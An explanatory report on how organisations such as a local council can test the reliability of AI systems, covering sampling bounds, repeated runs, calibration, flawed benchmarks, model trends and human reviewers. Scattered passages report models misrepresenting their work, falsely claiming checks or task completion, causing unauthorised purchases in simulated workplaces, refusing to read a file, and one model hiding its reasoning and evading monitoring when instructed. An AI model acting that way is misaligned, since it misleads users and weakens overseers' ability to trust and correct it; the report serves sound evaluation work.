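A narrow letter sorter does one task, so 300 cases without an error are enough to support a claim that it fails less than 1% of the time. If the council also uses a general-purpose system for 20 distinct tasks, such as summaries, draft replies and translations, making the same claim about each task requires 20 × 300 = 6,000 cases without an error. At a minute per case, checking them takes 100 hours instead of five, and a summary takes far longer than a minute to check.

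Even 6,000 cases may be too few. Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong if the true failure rate is right at the limit, so one misleading result among 20 tasks would not be surprising. To be 95% confident in all 20 bounds at once, the council would need about 600 cases without a failure for each task, or 12,000 in total.

Pooling the tasks is valid when the claim covers the whole workload and the sample contains each task in proportion to its use. Then 300 clean cases, 15 from each task, support a claim that the system fails on under 1% of the council's work overall. They are weak evidence about any one task, since 15 clean cases are compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%. Drug regulators face the same problem with side effects, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes applying the 3/n rule to age and gender subgroups.

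A system's success rate can vary widely even between tasks that look alike. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave agents 507 simulated office tasks, such as processing a refund or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts overall, but the rate was 81% in retail and 50% in travel bookings. A hotel that relied on the overall figure would get about 50% more failures than it expected.

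The bound also depends on the mix of letters staying the same. Suppose 2% of the council's letters are handwritten, and its test supports a claim that the system fails on at most 1% of letters overall. The claim would be true even if the system got half of the handwritten letters wrong and every typed one right, since half of 2% is 1%. If the handwritten share rose to 10%, that system would fail on 5% of letters. In the worst case, the bound grows by the same factor as the share of whichever kind of letter has increased most since the test, which here is fivefold. The test provides no bound for kinds of letters it didn't include.

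If the council has a separate failure rate for each kind of letter, it can recalculate the overall rate when the mix changes. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends this when test cases don't match real use. With failure rates of 0.5% for typed letters and 20% for handwritten ones, the overall rate would rise from 0.9% to 2.5% under the new mix. But a random sample of 300 letters would include only about six handwritten ones, too few to measure their failure rate, so the council would have to collect more of them.

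### Success once and success every time

Developers summarise repeated runs in two ways. One measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. The other, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, they are:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k

The first measure is useful when a success can be recognised easily, as when a program checks a mathematical proof. A resident who asks the council a question gets only one answer, so the council should care more about the second.

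With a 90% success rate on every task, five successes in a row occur 0.9^5 = 59% of the time. That figure changes if the failures are concentrated in certain tasks, although the average stays at 90%:

| How success varies between tasks | Average per run | At least one success in 5 | All 5 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 90% of the time | 90% | 99.999% | 59% |
| 80% of tasks always succeed, 20% succeed half the time | 90% | 99.4% | 81% |
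| 90% of tasks always succeed, 10% always fail | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The system in the middle row is easier to supervise than the one in the top row because people can take over the fifth of the tasks where it is unreliable, just as Sorter A was easier to supervise than Sorter B.

Claude Opus 5's results on the office tasks are much closer to the lower rows. If it had succeeded at its average rate of 66.5% on every task, it would have had a 0.03% chance of 20 successes in a row. Li and colleagues estimate that it does so on 47.5% of tasks. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, averaged 52% and succeeded at least once on 89% of tasks, but its estimated rate for 20 in a row is only 11%. The two models are therefore 15 points apart on a single attempt and 37 points apart on 20 successes in a row.

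Testers should calculate the measure for each task and then average the results, because applying the formula to the average success rate assumes that all tasks are equally hard. If a system succeeds in 18 of 20 runs of a task, 8,568 of the 15,504 possible sets of five runs contain only successes, so the estimate is 55%. Using 0.9^5 gives 59%, which tends to be too high because it allows the same successful run to count more than once. Each run must also start from the same state, because an agent that finds a refund already issued by its previous attempt is doing a different task.

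Repeated runs are not new cases, however. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty in an average success rate:

variance of the average = v/M + q/(N × M)

Here M is the number of tasks, N is the number of runs per task, v is the variance of the success rate between tasks, and q is the average variance between runs of the same task. More runs per task shrink only the second term. In their simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the average success rate was 48%, with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gives 2.5 points, which is far too low. Unlimited runs would reduce the error only to about 7.1 points, because there would still be only 20 tasks. For the same reason, running 100 letters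 three times each doesn't give the council the 300 cases it needs.

### Complete failures that one run can miss

Repeated runs can reveal failures that have little to do with accuracy. *Beyond accuracy* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on a clerical job in medical education. Each model received a 60-question endocrinology exam and had to fill in a table with eight facts about every question, such as its type, score, chapter and difficulty, but did not have to answer the questions. The researchers ran the job three times on each model through its ordinary website and counted a question as a success only if all eight entries were right.

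Five models succeeded on more than 90% of the questions, and the other seven on fewer than 70%. Three of those seven, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, made no errors in the runs they completed. But GLM-5.1 produced nothing in one of its three runs because it refused to read the file, and Kimi K2.6 produced nothing in one of three because the platform cut it off after six minutes. Gemini 3.5 Flash produced nothing in two of three, replying that it was only a language model. A tester who ran GLM-5.1 only once would have had a two-in-three chance of seeing a perfect result.

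Two other models failed so consistently that one run would have been enough to reject either of them. Qwen 3.7 returned five of the 60 questions every time. GPT-5.5 completed every run but got all eight entries right for only 26% of the questions, mostly because it shortened the descriptions of what each question tested.

A changed label is harder to notice than a missing table. The examiner had labelled one introductory question as requiring only awareness of the topic, but four models each changed the label to "mastery" in at least one run. Three of the four were among the five best performers. Someone who used such a table to assemble an exam would have no sign that the label had changed.

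The study covers one exam, and three runs are too few to estimate how often a model fails. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a perfect score in all three, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%. Three runs were enough to identify unreliable models, but not to confirm that the others were reliable. Repeating the exam also measures only consistency, one part of the reliability that Rabanser and colleagues assess with twelve metrics.

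### Testing a confidence score

If a system attaches a confidence score to its answers, the council can test the score on the same labelled letters. To measure calibration, testers group the answers by stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with the share it got right. The average gap, weighted by the size of the groups, is the expected calibration error. The score in this table covers 1,000 letters and has no gap in any group:

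| Stated confidence | Letters | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 300 | 255 | 45 | 85% |
| 90% | 400 | 360 | 40 | 90% |
| 95% | 300 | 285 | 15 | 95% |

The confidence score is perfectly calibrated, but it helps only a little if a clerk has time to open 300 letters. The 300 with the lowest confidence contain 45 of the 100 errors, compared with about 30 in a random 300. The other 55 errors are in letters the clerk doesn't open.

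The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets you would win, counting a tie as half a win, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. In the table, the right answer has the higher confidence in 45% of pairs and ties in 33.5%, which gives an AUROC of 0.45 + 0.335/2, or about 0.62.

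A badly calibrated score can be far more useful. If the system gave 99% confidence to all 900 right answers and 95% to all 100 wrong ones, it would be far too confident in its errors, but its AUROC would be 1. The clerk could correct every error by opening only the 100 letters marked 95%.

Real scores fall well short of that. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, found that published AUROC values for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model had to discard 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85 it would still lose about 28%, and the loss would be negligible only at 0.95 or above.

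### How a test can mislead

The calculations so far depend on testers knowing which outputs are right, and often they don't. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of expert knowledge. It confirmed only 668 as originally written, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised version. Easier tests have fewer faults, but their quality varies. *Jais 3* (2026) audited a set of Arabic tests and removed 5.3% of their 69,168 questions. The share removed ranged from 0.6% of one test to 18.2% of another, and about half of the removed questions had a wrong reference answer.

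Wrong labels limit what a test can show. If clerks mislabel 2% of 300 letters, a perfect sorter will appear to make six mistakes, and the council will never see the clean result it needs. Rechecking only the apparent failures would correct those six but miss any letter on which the clerk and the system made the same mistake. The council should therefore also recheck a sample of the apparent successes.

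Automatic scoring introduces errors too. In the medical exam study, Doubao's accuracy was 72.8% when the researchers compared its entries with the answer key character by character, and 99.4% when they ignored differences in spacing and punctuation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test OpenAI had earlier recommended, are broken. Some reject correct code because it differs from one particular solution, while others accept incomplete code. The best models pass 80% of the tasks, so they must be passing at least a third of the broken ones, and those passes are poor evidence of skill.

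A model may also have seen the test questions in training. *BenchMarker* (2026) flags 38% of ARC, a set of school science questions, as contaminated in this way, and reports that these tend to be easier for models. The US standards institute NIST now runs a programme that tests models on data their developers cannot see in advance, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Testing on a council's private letters offers much the same protection, as long as nobody publishes them or lets a supplier train on them.

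Testers increasingly use language models as graders, because paying people to read thousands of summaries is expensive. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how a grader's mistakes distort the score. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. A system that is right 50% of the time will score 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%, while one that is right 95% of the time will score only 87%. The grader's mistakes raise the weaker system's score and lower the stronger one's, so the real gap of 45 points shrinks to 27.

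If the testers know both of the grader's error rates, they can undo the distortion:

true accuracy = (score − share of wrong answers accepted) / (1 − share of wrong answers accepted − share of right answers rejected)

For the better system, this gives (0.87 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30 − 0.10) = 0.95. To learn the error rates, people have to label a sample of answers themselves. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, it takes about 200 labelled answers to narrow the true accuracy to a range of 10 percentage points, however many answers the model grades.

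That is much too coarse for a claim of under 1%. People could recheck everything the grader rejects, which would remove its false alarms, but the grader would still miss 30% of the real errors. Finding no errors in 300 cases would therefore support an upper bound of only 3/(0.7 × 300), or 1.4%. The people who label the sample also make mistakes, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that these carry over into the grader's measured error rates. A council that wants to rely on a model grader, or later to measure its own reviewers, should therefore start with a set of letters that two clerks have labelled independently, with a third settling any disagreements.

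## Whether a more capable model will be more reliable

A council whose test turns up too many errors could wait for a better model. Newer models usually get more cases right, but their remaining errors don't necessarily become easier to predict or less harmful. In the evidence up to late 2026, newer models break fewer rules and estimate their overall success rate better, but they have improved much less at getting the same result every time and at telling which of their answers are wrong.

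Even if Sorter B made half as many errors, clerks would still have to read every letter to catch them all. Training can also make a model more accurate but less cautious. Among the GPT models up to 2023, later ones gave wrong answers where earlier ones had avoided the question. People also give harder jobs to more capable systems, so a new model may fail as often as the old one did.

### How the Princeton researchers tested agents

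Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University compared 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model worked as an agent on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated airline customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

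Every agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature (which controls how randomly a model picks its words) to zero where they could. At that setting, any differences between runs came from other sources, such as rounding in the provider's computers.

They also ran the tasks under changed conditions. GPT-4o reworded each instruction in five ways that kept its meaning, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. One program made tool calls fail at random, and another changed data formats, for example from 14:00 to 2:00 PM. After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its result from 0 to 100.

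The twelve metrics fall under four dimensions:

- Consistency covers whether repeated runs of a task end the same way, follow similar steps and use similar amounts of computing.
- Robustness is the share of an agent's normal success rate that survives faults, format changes and rephrasing, so an agent that drops from 80% to 68% scores 0.85.
- Predictability covers calibration and discrimination, which the Brier score combines by subtracting the average squared gap between confidence and result from 1.
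- Safety covers how often an agent breaks a rule, such as refunding the wrong amount, and how much harm this could do.

The overall reliability score averages the first three. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, since an average could hide a rare disaster.

Their measure of whether runs end the same way is:

outcome consistency = the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if all its runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. At p = 0.9 the score is 0.8² = 0.64, so an agent that fails one run in ten scores more than a third below the maximum. With five runs, a task can score only 1, 0.36 (when one run differs from the other four) or 0.04 (when the runs split three to two).

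An earlier version of the formula gave a score of 0 to every task with mixed results, which made agents look less consistent than they were. The researchers corrected it after readers pointed out the mistake, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website where they publish their results.

### What improved and what barely did

The table shows six of the 15 agents on Princeton's leaderboard, in order of accuracy. Guessing would give a discrimination score of 0.5.

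| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Share of tasks with no rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 67% |
| 27.6% | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 84% |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 91% |
| 66.5% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 96% |
| 74.6% | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 98% |
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 99% |

Rule-breaking fell steadily, although even the newest agents sometimes charged or refunded the wrong amount. Calibration also improved greatly, especially in Claude models.

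The most accurate agent's confidence, however, was barely better than chance at separating its successes from its failures, an ability called discrimination. On τ-bench, discrimination improved in recent models, but only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 discriminated well enough that discarding their least confident results would raise accuracy even modestly. On GAIA, discrimination did not improve noticeably, and it got worse in some of the newest models.

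As accuracy increased across the agents, outcome consistency fell and then rose. The least accurate agent scored 0.80, largely because it failed the same tasks every time, while the agent that succeeded half the time was the least consistent. Even the most accurate agent, at 0.85, must have had mixed results on roughly 16% to 23% of tasks, because mixed results lower a task's own score by either 0.64 or 0.96 from a perfect 1.

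Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a problem, so they vary more from run to run. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Models trained to reason in steps were generally more reliable than others, though their accuracy had improved faster than their reliability.

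Overall, reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. Rephrasing an instruction did little harm to most of the leading models' performance on τ-bench but markedly lowered the performance of several on GAIA. One likely reason is that τ-bench offers only a limited set of actions, whereas an agent that slightly misreads a GAIA question may start an entirely different web search. Sorting letters into five departments is more like τ-bench, so the council has more reason to expect improvement in sorting than in open-ended research.

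### How much weight the Princeton results can bear

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in capability brought only small gains in reliability. Their leaderboard supports a milder conclusion. Across the 15 agents, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. An agent with accuracy ten points higher scores, on average, about 0.026 higher on reliability. Whether that is a small gain depends on the scale, and nobody has established how much a difference of 0.026 matters to a user.

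Part of that link comes from how the score is calculated. An agent that always states its average success rate as its confidence gets a Brier score of 0.75 if it succeeds half the time and 0.91 if it succeeds 90% of the time. In both cases its confidence is the same for every task, so it can't be used to tell which tasks failed. Some of the measured gain in predictability may therefore only reflect higher accuracy.

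The test of tool failures was also mild. Nearly all agents did well on it, but the published procedure retries a failed call up to three times before a fault is reported to the agent. At the stated probabilities, that happens in only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

Two sets of tasks are a narrow sample of what agents do, and each of the 26 airline tasks counts for almost 4 percentage points. The researchers built one agent design for each set, and different tools and instructions might have produced different results. They used GPT-4o, which can make mistakes, to identify which rules the agents had broken. Some agents had also visited websites that host GAIA's answers, and a file the agents could access contained the answers too. The researchers blocked access to both before producing the final results.

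The study doesn't cover the best models available in December 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4, which gives buyers another reason for caution. The best evidence on these three models comes from tests of factual accuracy and the developers' own reports.

### Reasoning training and abstention

Training that makes a model better at solving problems can make it worse at declining to answer when it should. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 collections of questions. Some questions had no known answer, some had a false premise, and some gave too little information, such as a resident asking when "the deadline" is without naming the application. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Training models to reason in steps made them 24% worse at abstaining on average, and they got worse even in mathematics and science,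 which this training targets. Rewarding only correct results could cause this, because abstaining then earns no reward.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem can be solved, yet fail to abstain when it can't, so the failure doesn't seem to come from a lack of information. The paper also proposes a method for improving abstention. Developers may therefore be able to fix much of this through training, without waiting for a more capable model.

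Test results for a newer model suggest that capability sometimes helps. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of test results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model rejected false premises 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In a test of factual questions in several languages, Mythos Preview gave the fewest wrong answers (12.1%), but it did so by answering "unsure" to 55.2% of the questions. These models all come from one developer, and they differ in both training and size.

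### Longer reasoning and erratic errors

More capable models can work on a problem for longer, which affects the kind of errors they make. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides models' errors into bias and variance, and calls the share that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Suppose a system has to send a letter to the Housing department. If it sends the letter to Parks in all ten runs, the error is bias. If it picks Housing in some runs and various other departments in the rest, much of the error is variance.

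Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning and acting, on every task and leading model they measured. The effect of model size varied between experiments, and they conclude that scale alone is unlikely to eliminate incoherence.

The result concerns the share of errors that are erratic, which can rise even as the total number of errors falls. If an old model makes 100 errors, 40 of them erratic, and a new one makes 20, 15 of them erratic, the erratic share has risen from 40% to 75%, but there are 80 fewer errors to find. Erratic errors can also be easier for a reviewer to catch, because running the same case again may produce a different answer and so reveal a problem. Rerunning the case does not expose a consistent error, such as sending the letter to Parks every time.

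### Fabrication rates over time

Developers have cut factual errors considerably, though not with every new model. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares four models on real ChatGPT conversations in which the model could search the web. GPT-4o made incorrect claims 12.9% of the time, and o3, a reasoning model, did so 12.7% of the time. For GPT-5 with reasoning, the rate was 4.5%. The share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim rose from 20.6% for GPT-4o to 22.0% for o3, then fell to 4.8% for GPT-5 with reasoning.

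Google DeepMind (2025) reported a similar drop in error rate from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, by 55% on questions that required search and by 35% on questions the model had to answer from memory. Every model in that comparison still scored below 70% overall.

*AA-Omniscience*, a test of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software, separates models that know more from models that guess less, which the figures above do not. It subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. When the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced it in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0, so they gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy. On the harder version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads in late 2026 with 54. Claude Fable 5.1 gives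 the highest percentage of right answers but scores 46, because it also gives more wrong answers than Gemini 4 Carbon.

The published scores are enough to work out how the two models differ:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered or only partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% |

Fable 5.1 gives about nine more right answers per hundred questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong ones. With a three-point penalty for each wrong answer, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 close to zero. A user who can easily check answers might still prefer Fable 5.1, but a council that publishes them unchecked should not.

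Artificial Analysis also calculates a hallucination rate, which is essentially Zhou and colleagues' ratio of wrong answers to all failures. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a rate of 91% for Gemini 3 Flash. The rate is 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, a drop too large for the revised questions to explain. Fable 5.1's rate, calculated from its other scores, is about 70%.

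This rate ranges from 4% to about 70% among leading models, even though they are similarly capable, so the developers' choices must matter a great deal. A low rate doesn't require much capability. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis reported was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with little factual knowledge.

Accuracy has risen more steadily. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on an older Artificial Analysis leaderboard, at 57%, compared with 68% for Fable 5.1 on the harder questions.

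A new model can also be less cautious than its predecessor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower, though within the margin of error. The model was less likely than earlier ones to claim falsely that it had finished a task, but it was more likely than other recent Claude models to follow standing instructions to assert something false that seemed fairly harmless.

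### Actions and false reports

The largest recent improvements are in what agents do and how they describe it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, released earlier that year. Astra made substantially fewer factual errors in conversations that users had flagged as containing mistakes. When a task needed a search tool that was unavailable, Sol was ten times as likely as Astra not to mention the problem. Sol also misrepresented its work on programming tasks four times as often as Astra, for example by reporting checks it had not made.

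OpenAI also placed both models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, where every task could be completed safely. Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. When OpenAI added a policy on when to ask for the user's approval, the rate fell to 8.0% for Sol and 3.0% for Astra. Astra, the newer model, therefore did better without the policy than Sol did with it.

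OpenAI designed these tests to provoke failures, so failures should be less common in ordinary use. It also trained Astra specifically to take care with consequential actions. The improvement shows that a new model can be much more reliable when its developer works on the problem, but it doesn't prove that capability alone brings reliability. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that targeted training also explains the gains in calibration and rule-following in their study, although companies disclose too little about their training to confirm it.

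A buyer need not care whether the gain came from capability or from special training, but the distinction matters for forecasting, because special training helps only with the faults that developers have chosen to work on. The fall in visible misbehaviour may also overstate the improvement, because misbehaviour may have become easier to hide. OpenAI found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what its written reasoning reveals, and that Astra could sometimes evade monitoring when instructed to try.

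### When errors become rare

The best argument for relying on capability is that a system that almost always succeeds must, mathematically, be consistent. If an agent's average success rate a is above one half, its outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)², however the failures are spread among the tasks. This minimum is 0.81 at a success rate of 95%, 0.96 at 99% and 0.996 at 99.9%. Low consistency can therefore persist only while errors remain common.

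The same formula explains why better models may seem to make no progress for a while. If an agent's success rate on every task rises from 10% to 50%, its score falls from 0.64 to 0, and it doesn't return to 0.64 until the success rate reaches 90%. Some of the agents in the Princeton study may have been in the middle of this range.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that perfect accuracy would bring consistency but reply that current models are far from it on realistic tasks. They add that researchers keep devising harder tests as models improve, so the middle range of accuracy, where models are inconsistent, will remain relevant. This is a good reply for people who always want an agent to do the hardest work it can, but it is weaker for the council, whose letters will be no harder next year. On a fixed job, successive models can improve past the inconsistent range and become consistently accurate.

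Even a high accuracy rate does not show where the remaining errors are or how much harm they do. At 99.9% accuracy, one of the council's 1,000 weekly letters would go to the wrong department, and that letter could be a parking complaint or an eviction notice.

Testing each new model on the same tasks would help settle the dispute. If errors kept falling towards zero and consistency rose with accuracy, even in models without special training for reliability, then greater capability would probably make models reliable enough for many jobs. The doubters would be right if new models kept gaining accuracy but abstaining less, as Mythos 5.1 did, or if the remaining errors came with high confidence. They could also cite differences in consistency between models with nearly equal accuracy. On Princeton's leaderboard, one agent with 50.3% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.55, while another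 with 49.9% has 0.67.

### Deciding whether to wait

How long a buyer would have to wait depends on how reliable the system needs to be. For brainstorming, variation between runs is useful, and a wrong idea does little harm. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a good assistant if someone reviews its work, but is unacceptable if its output takes effect without review.

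Air Canada's chatbot had no such reviewer. It told a customer that he could claim a discount for bereaved travellers after his trip, so he bought a full-fare ticket to a family funeral. The airline refused the refund because its policy did not allow claims after travel, and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay damages.

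Some industries require much higher reliability. The strictest level of one industrial safety standard requires a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000. US aviation rules set a target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

Suppose a general-purpose system misroutes 3% of the council's letters, and each new generation of models halves that rate, which is roughly the pace of Google DeepMind's improvement on search questions. It would take five generations for the rate to fall below 0.1% and twelve for it to fall below one in 100,000. Both are too long to wait, and the pace may not hold, since o3 brought almost no improvement over GPT-4o on ChatGPT traffic.

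If the current system would save clerks ten hours a week, waiting a year for a better model would leave them with 520 more hours of work. The council could start by using the system for parking complaints and leave eviction notices to the clerks. It can repeat its test on each new model and hand over another kind of letter only when the results justify it.

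## How many errors human reviewers catch

Until a system's errors are rare enough to ignore, the organisation using it depends on people to find them. In most experiments, reviewers missed about half or more of the errors that had no visible signs, and they were often confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

Suppose the council's system misroutes 30 letters in 1,000 and clerks detect 12 of those errors. Their catch rate, the share of the system's errors that reviewers detect, is 40%. The other 18 letters still go to the wrong department, so the residual error rate, the share of all outputs that remain wrong after review, is 1.8%. Clerks can also make false rejections, where they reject a correct output, such as by moving a letter out of the right department. A clerk who rejected every letter would have a catch rate of 100%, so a catch rate means little unless we also know how often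 reviewers make false rejections.

### Programmers

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six small programming jobs, such as totalling the charges and refunds on members' accounts. A coding agent wrote the code. Participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent, but it had to pass automatic checks before they could hand it in. The researchers had told them that these checks covered only basic functions. The agent's code was correct in two of the jobs, and the researchers had planted an error in each of the other four. The checks missed the error in two of these. In the other two, the code failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the fault.

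Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors with a recorded outcome (39%). For 34 of the 43 errors they missed (79%), they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily noticed the visible failures, but the comment had already described the problem.

The catch rate depended heavily on the error. In the billing job, the agent ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and 9 of 12 participants fixed this. In a timetable job, it treated a class that ends at 10:00 as overlapping with one that starts at 10:00, and only 1 of 12 fixed this. The 39% average might therefore have been very different with another six errors.

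More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent errors. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. But there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the figures for those two groups represent about 2 errors fixed out of 12 and 8 out of 14. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but often they only reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to review its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the error, such as a wrong total. They understood the evidence in 30 of those cases and repaired the code in 26. Two more repairs came about in other ways. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on jobs where they dealt with the error and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time must have gone into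 the repair.

A recent visible failure may have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct job came in between. That second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. Overall, participants fixed 39% of the silent errors that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after one. They fixed 10 of 36 in the first half of the session and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done, though practice could also explain some of that improvement.

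Asking programmers to review less code does not solve the problem. Some researchers have proposed that people review a few assertions written by a model instead of reading the whole program. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it isn't. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether programmers can judge such assertions correctly. In one example, a program reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given limit. The model's assertion skips pairs of equal numbers, so it would wrongly raise an error when the program correctly reports that 5 and 5 are close together.

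Each of 86 Python programmers judged ten assertions, half of them wrong, in a session of 45 to 60 minutes. They accepted 74% of the correct assertions and caught 49% of the wrong ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 for both kinds. Unlike the errors in the previous experiment, these were real mistakes by language models, though the researchers chose which ones to show. Plain-language explanations did not help overall. Poor explanations led to worse judgements than good ones, and left programmers more confident than they were with no explanation.

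Experiments on the security of AI-assisted code have had mixed results. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) summarises an experiment in which developers who used an early OpenAI model wrote less secure code on four of five tasks but considered it more secure. Another experiment, with 58 participants, found only marginal differences, and a third, with 25, found that the coding assistant Copilot improved security on the harder of two problems. These experiments measured the security of the finished code, which also depends on the quality of the model's suggestions, so they do not show what share of errors the participants caught.

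### Doctors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine did not flag. Researchers have studied it in medicine since long before chatbots. One of the clearest experiments used suggestions with only a few possible values, the kind a narrow system produces.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues describe an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each image, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often radiologists gave the correct rating.

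| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was correct | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. The figures do not show how many of these images they would have rated correctly with no suggestion, so bad advice may not have caused every mistake. But the gap between the two columns is large, and it shrinks with experience. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging decisions, also found that more training gave strong protection, though its researchers consider the sample too small to generalise from.

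Doctors who use chatbots have to judge a written diagnosis and the reasoning behind it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of this that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. One group received the recommendations unchanged, while the other received a version in which the researchers had inserted serious errors for three of the six patients.

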